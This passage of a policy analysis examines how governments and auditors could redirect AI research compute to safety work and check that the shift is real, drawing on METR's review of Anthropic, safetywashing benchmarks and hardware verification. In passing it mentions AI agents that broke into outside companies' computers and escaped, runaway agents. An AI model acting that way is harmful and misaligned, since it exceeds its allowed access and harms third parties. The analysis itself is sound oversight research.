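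If compute doubles every year, permanently redirecting 7.5% of research compute would cause a one-time delay of about six weeks, only a fifth of a seven-month lead. Competition with China is therefore a serious objection to a long pause by the United States alone, but a much weaker one to redirection on this scale.

### Using the lead

A lead in AI has little value unless a country uses it. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to lengthen its lead so that it has more time and bargaining power to deal with automated AI research. It recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection of model weights, and action against companies that train on American models' answers. Tighter controls could make Beijing less willing to negotiate, and they give Chinese companies another reason to develop their own chips. Lifland's objection that making AI safe will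 take far longer than any plausible lead still applies. A few extra months are most useful for short projects, such as repairing software or testing a monitoring system.

Defensive work also keeps its value if the United States loses its lead in AI. A repaired hospital network is harder to break into whether the attacker uses an American or a Chinese model, and early warning of a new disease helps no matter who made the pathogen. The United States would need these defences even more if it fell behind.

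The armed forces don't always want software flaws repaired. Intelligence agencies use unrepaired flaws to break into foreign computers, and American officials decide case by case whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the software's maker. A laboratory that sent its findings to the military first could leave hospitals exposed to a flaw that the government wanted to exploit. Contracts for defensive work should therefore let the laboratory notify the software's maker at once.

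A country can also make its restraint conditional. The United States could offer to limit automated AI research once China adopted the same limit, and to lift that limit if either side stopped allowing inspections. Neither government would have to trust the other's intentions, but each would need to detect cheating before falling behind.

Biological weapons show the risk of disarming without inspections. Nixon ended the American programme without waiting for other countries to do the same, and the 1972 treaty banning such weapons did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme. The United States could take that risk because it still had nuclear weapons. A government that thinks AI will decide the balance of power won't take the same risk.

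### A halt that keeps today's applications running

Scher and colleagues propose a much broader agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards AI far beyond human ability, while people keep using existing AI. The halt could last for decades, until researchers know how to build the more advanced systems safely.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
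| Fewer than 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban would start at one hundredth of the training-run size at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to regulate American developers. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would reach the limit in about seven hours. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, since these could make a small training run as dangerous as a large one is today.

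Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level of training, though they could pass the lower threshold in 18 days. Inspectors would check whether larger clusters were running existing models or training new ones.

Barring laboratories from using their largest clusters to train stronger models would redirect more compute than any other proposal discussed here. They would have to use those clusters to run existing models for customers, hospitals or scientists, or give up the chips. Most businesses would keep the AI tools they already had.

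The limit would make some useful new tools harder to build. Evo 2, the genome model, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion units of genetic code. By the standard estimate of six calculations per parameter per unit, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, more than twice the limit. The coalition would need to make exceptions for models like this and stop developers from disguising general-purpose models as scientific ones.

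Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead, cost companies and investors money, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think the plan is worth these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Readers who think the risk is far smaller, or that alignment research can keep up, will find the drawbacks too great. Supporters and critics agree that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt the plan.

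### The talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China have taken a much smaller step. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* reports that China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

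A channel for communicating about incidents could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. This is a practical worry after a summer in which American models broke into outside companies' computers. But a channel wouldn't limit anyone's training or redirect any chips to other uses. The Institute for Progress wants the two governments to use their dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to check compliance. That work would be useful even if neither side was ready to slow down, because neither could rely on an offer to slow down conditionally without a way to check that the other was complying.

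American companies also have concerns about the talks. Caroline Zier, a former senior Pentagon official who leads OpenAI's national security strategy work, told a conference in November to "be very aware" of what information China would give in return, Broadband Breakfast reports. The advice is sensible, though it comes from a company with secrets to protect. The safest subjects to start with are probably those where sharing gives away little, such as how to recognise an escaped AI agent or whom to contact about one.

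### Guarding weights and sharing findings

A government worried about China will want laboratories to protect their model weights from theft. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that companies couldn't yet stop the most capable states from stealing weights, and would probably need help from national security agencies. The Institute for Progress wants the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to agree on security guidelines and test them in a government facility.

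Tight security makes it harder to serve civilian users. Each additional data centre that holds a model's weights gives thieves another target, and a clinic with only an ordinary internet connection can't use a model on an isolated machine.

Hosted access avoids part of this conflict. On 1 December 2026, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* reported that Anthropic had put Mythos 5.2 on a restricted Amazon cloud service for the US government. Public-sector security teams that pass Anthropic's checks can use the model there without receiving its weights. Some participants in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July. The participants counted these flaws themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how many were serious or how many had been repaired.

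Approved customers can also use the service for data covered by American arms export rules. The same secure channel can therefore serve both weapons suppliers and civilian agencies, so a laboratory should report how much of its capacity goes to each.

Governments can protect weights without keeping research findings secret, but they can easily extend secrecy from one to the other. Daniel Gross, an economist at Duke University, measured the harm from keeping findings secret in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order forbade disclosure, halted work on the application and barred the inventor from seeking a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, so Gross could track the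 inventions afterwards.

He compared secret inventions with others in the same technical fields and tracked patenting by companies that had received secrecy orders. These companies turned away from the affected fields. Secrecy also made the inventions harder to bring to market, and later inventors built on them less. The orders do seem to have achieved their purpose of keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

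Officials chose the most sensitive inventions for secrecy, so these differed from the open ones from the start. Some of the later decline could reflect falling demand for wartime technology. Comparing inventions within the same fields reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Still, the results suggest that a few years of secrecy can do harm that lasts after the inventions become public.

AI laboratories would probably suffer this loss sooner. When a new generation of models arrives every few weeks or months, a method for detecting deception that stays secret for two years may be obsolete before any other laboratory can use it. A government could avoid much of the loss by letting laboratories publish safety methods unless a reviewer objects within a fixed time.

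### What one country can do alone

The United States could remove many of these obstacles without China's agreement.

| Obstacle | Who can remove it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Officials punish a laboratory for limiting military use | One country | Narrower procurement laws and quick court review |
| Defence contracts take scarce staff from civilian work | One country | Civilian contracts with reserved staff and compute |
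| Secrecy rules delay safety research | One country | A deadline for reviewing each finding |
| Thieves may copy the weights | Mostly one country | Better security and hosted access |
| Rivals buy advanced chips elsewhere | A group of allies | Joint export controls |
| A long slowdown gives away the lead | The United States and China, then other countries | Matching limits with inspections |
| Foreign companies publish dangerous weights | All countries with capable developers | Shared limits on publication |

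Allies matter for chips because companies in the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan make much of the chipmaking equipment and many of the most advanced processors. Even an agreement between the United States and China would eventually need other members. Scher and colleagues expect that the next closest country could catch up within a couple of years if only those two stopped.

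## Checking that resources have really moved

A laboratory that says it is moving staff and chips to safety work may be doing so, or may have renamed teams already doing that work. To tell which, an outsider has to ask whether the resources moved, whether the work matches its label, and whether it would have happened anyway.

### Did the resources move?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed fourteen measures of how far AI is automating AI research and the consequences. With small changes, four of them would be suitable for detecting redirection, though they weren't designed for it.

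| Measure | What it records | Change needed to detect redirection |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute | Calculations spent on each stage of training, on tests, on experiments, on internal use of models and on customers | Separate safety work within each category |
| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of all research spending | Calculate it for safety and capability teams separately |
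| Researcher time | Share of working time spent on each activity, as tracked by software | Record the project as well as the activity |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers in each team, leaving out product and business staff | Count again after six and twelve months |

Companies already hold much of this information. They track compute closely to control costs, and software could label each job as it reaches the cluster. The categories would be less reliable, because each company would define its own, and one might classify work as safety that another classifies as product quality. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies would collect most of the data themselves, which makes the data hard to verify.

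The capital share, the fraction of a team's budget spent on compute, shows whether staff who changed teams kept their computing power. Suppose capability teams spend 90% of their budget on compute, or $9 for every dollar of other costs, while the safety team spends 50%, or $1 for every dollar. A researcher who moves to the safety team on the same salary and gets the team's usual amount of compute has a ninth of what they had before. The measure can mislead because it also rises when chips become more expensive or a team wastes them.

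Time tracking raises privacy concerns, and it misses ideas people have on the way home. However, it would catch an engineer who has joined the safety team on paper but still spends three days a week on the old project.

Outsiders need amounts as well as shares, both measured from a date before the announcement. In the next table, a laboratory starts with $10 billion of research compute and spends 10% of it on safety. Its compute budget then doubles.

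| Safety share after the budget doubles | Safety compute | Frontier compute | Change in frontier compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 billion | $18 billion | Up 100% |
| 20% | $4 billion | $16 billion | Up 78% |
| 55% | $11 billion | $9 billion | None |

If the laboratory spends 55% of its budget on safety, that is $11 billion, and frontier work gets the same $9 billion as before. If it spends 20% on safety, it could truthfully announce that it had doubled safety's share and quadrupled safety spending, even though its spending on frontier work had grown by more than three quarters.

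Frontier development can speed up even when its budget is frozen. If better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given score, spending the same $9 billion as last year buys what would have cost $18 billion with the old methods. Chan and colleagues therefore also want companies to track how much the compute needed for each level of performance falls from year to year.

### Does the work match its label?

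In 2024 many benchmarks that developers used to show progress on safety mostly measured how capable a model was. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used that title word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, and devised a test for benchmarks that make it easy:

1. Collect many models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge.
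2. Combine them into one capability score per model. Ren and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of benchmarks along which models differ most. For 26 chat models, this single score captured about 71% of the variation.
3. Rank the models by capability and again by the safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the rankings agree.

The last step uses Spearman's correlation. When no models tie, it is

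ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the gap between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that two neighbours swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90%. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
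|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
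| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A laboratory could have raised its scores on the first four benchmarks just by training a bigger model. On the benchmarks with negative figures, more capable models behaved worse, so progress would have needed separate work.

A benchmark's name was a poor guide to which group it fell into. Two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had very different correlations with accuracy across chat models, 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for the other. The Brier score rewards a model for being right as well as for having the right level of confidence.

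These results are dated, since the models tested included Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far weaker than those of 2026. A benchmark's correlation can change as models improve or as developers train them to score well on it. The sample was also small. With 26 models, a correlation much below 40% is hard to distinguish from chance, and several of the models came from the same families.

Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either. A test that assigned scores at random would also have a low correlation. A high correlation doesn't prove that a particular project was worthless, because a new training method might improve a model's safety score without changing its capability. An auditor should treat a high correlation as a warning, then measure both scores before and after the project. If safety improved no more than the gain in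 capability would predict, the laboratory has relabelled capability research as safety work.

The test doesn't apply to work such as software repair, where an auditor can count the fixes that users have installed.

### Would it have happened anyway?

To measure additionality, an auditor has to compare the result with what the laboratory had already planned. A laboratory might announce that it has moved 60 people from capability research to safety when it had planned to expand both teams anyway and is hiring replacements for most of those who moved.

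| Team | Before | Planned for this year | Actual | Difference from plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 100 | 140 | 160 | +20 |
| Capability | 400 | 500 | 490 | −10 |

All 60 people really moved, but the safety team is only 20 people larger than it would have been, and the capability team only 10 smaller. Similarly, if a government gives a laboratory $10 million for alignment research and the laboratory cuts its own alignment budget by $7 million, the grant has added only $3 million to alignment funding.

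The planned figures are the hardest to verify, because a company that wants credit has reason to claim that it had planned very little. Companies could file their plans with an auditor every quarter, before they know what they will announce. Older records, such as hardware reservations, would also help. Chan and colleagues note that pretraining requires these reservations months in advance, so they show roughly what a laboratory meant to do before it changed course.

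An auditor could also compare laboratories. If safety teams grew by 60% at a company that made a pledge and by 45% at companies that didn't, the pledge might explain the 15-point difference. This would be weak evidence, because there are so few frontier laboratories and they all respond to the same incidents and critics, but it would be better than crediting the pledge with the full 60%. The US programme for former weapons scientists shows the risk of not checking, since more than half of the people in the payment records that auditors obtained claimed no weapons experience.

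### What company reports leave out

A company's own report is the easiest source to get and the easiest to slant. METR (2026), the nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR thought a staff survey in the report provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

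In its next report, in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording was defensible, but it was more reassuring than the private evidence.

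An outside reviewer with access to both versions could correct that impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### METR's measurement of Anthropic's speed

METR published that review on 5 November alongside a more ambitious study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study is the closest anyone has come to the kind of inspection that redirection would need. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined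 internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR accepts donations but takes no payment from laboratories, though the laboratories give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though the range around that estimate is wide.

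| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 times also believable |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make later growth look faster. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

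METR was confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but called that number very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, a figure from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Engineers who write code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

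The results depended on models that outsiders could not see, three of which had finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's estimate was higher because it included newer unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could believe that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. A laboratory that holds back its releases can therefore look slower while its research accelerates.

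Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but it also suits the company. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and any future reviewer should insist on the same right. Letting a government agency or a second auditor see the redacted evidence would be better still.

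This kind of measurement is too coarse to detect a small redirection. If moving 7.5% of research compute slowed progress by the same proportion, the index would fall from 1.9 to about 1.76, well inside the margin of error. Detecting a shift of that size requires records of the resources themselves.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Eleven weeks is also too short to see whether transferred staff stay in their new roles. Anthropic has committed to having embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a laboratory for long periods. Amodei wants the law to require them, and WSOC-TV quotes him as saying they should have "employee-like access" and assess safety practices independently. McCandlish said METR's study was separate from this commitment but illustrated well why evaluators would help.

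An evaluator with that access could see which jobs get chips first when the cluster is full, and whether a safety team's requests go to the back of the queue after a rival releases a model. Published reports rarely include such details. But evaluators who spend a year among a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, and evaluators who depend on the company for access have a reason to avoid offending it. A public body could reduce both problems by appointing the evaluators, rotating them between laboratories and receiving their findings directly.

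Employees can also report whether resources have moved. Outsiders learned that OpenAI's Superalignment team had never received its promised compute when people familiar with its work told a reporter. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to protect whistleblowers in AI companies, which would cost much less than creating a new inspectorate.

Cloud providers can check a laboratory's totals for rented chips, because their bills show how many it rented and when, independently of its own accounts. The bills don't normally show what the chips were used for.

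### What chips can reveal

Hardware checks could make those records harder to falsify. The Institute for Progress proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop these checks, with shared test equipment, prize competitions and eventually a data centre where inspectors could fully verify all activity. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor compute in other countries without their help.

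Chips and network equipment can record how many calculations a cluster performs, how much data its machines exchange and how much power they draw. A large pretraining run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, while serving customers produces many small, separate jobs that rise and fall with demand. Inspectors might therefore be able to confirm that a cluster had not carried out a large pretraining run. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, because models spend much of it generating attempts at tasks, which closely resembles serving customers.

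In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger method. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were training, and inspectors could later re-run parts of the training to check the developer's account. Inspectors could then determine what a laboratory had trained and how much compute it had used, provided they knew where all its chips were.

The purpose of a computation is harder to check, because different uses can involve similar calculations. Training a model to stop deceiving users involves the same kinds of calculation as training it to write better code, and a chip scanning a hospital's software for flaws does much the same as one scanning an attack target's. To tell these uses apart, an inspector needs the program, the data and some idea of who will receive the results. A secure chip could certify that it ran a particular program, but someone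 would still have to read the program and judge its purpose. Even then, a laboratory could run a genuine alignment experiment and later use the findings to build a more capable model.

Hardware checks are therefore better suited to enforcing a limit on training than to proving that the freed chips did something useful.

### Signs of failure

Several warning signs are visible without any special equipment:

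- The pledge has no denominator, so nobody knows what it is a percentage of, as with the reported figures for OpenAI's August shift. A credible pledge gives an amount for each quarter.
- The money stays unspent. Donors should publish payments and recipients, and for credits they should publish how much the recipients actually used.
- Staff drift back. If 150 people move to safety work and a tenth of those remaining return to their old teams each month, about 80 are left after six months and 42 after a year. A headcount taken on the day of the announcement would miss this.
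- The laboratory delays a new model while its other capability research speeds up. Compute that would have gone to pretraining can go to reinforcement learning or to AI agents that design the next model.

Anthropic's current delay will be a good test of the last sign. Pretraining is due to begin in January, or later if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. METR stopped collecting data a month before Amodei announced the delay, so its estimate can't show what the delay achieved. A second measurement in the spring could show this if METR again included unreleased models and Anthropic also disclosed how much compute went to reinforcement learning and automated research during the delay.
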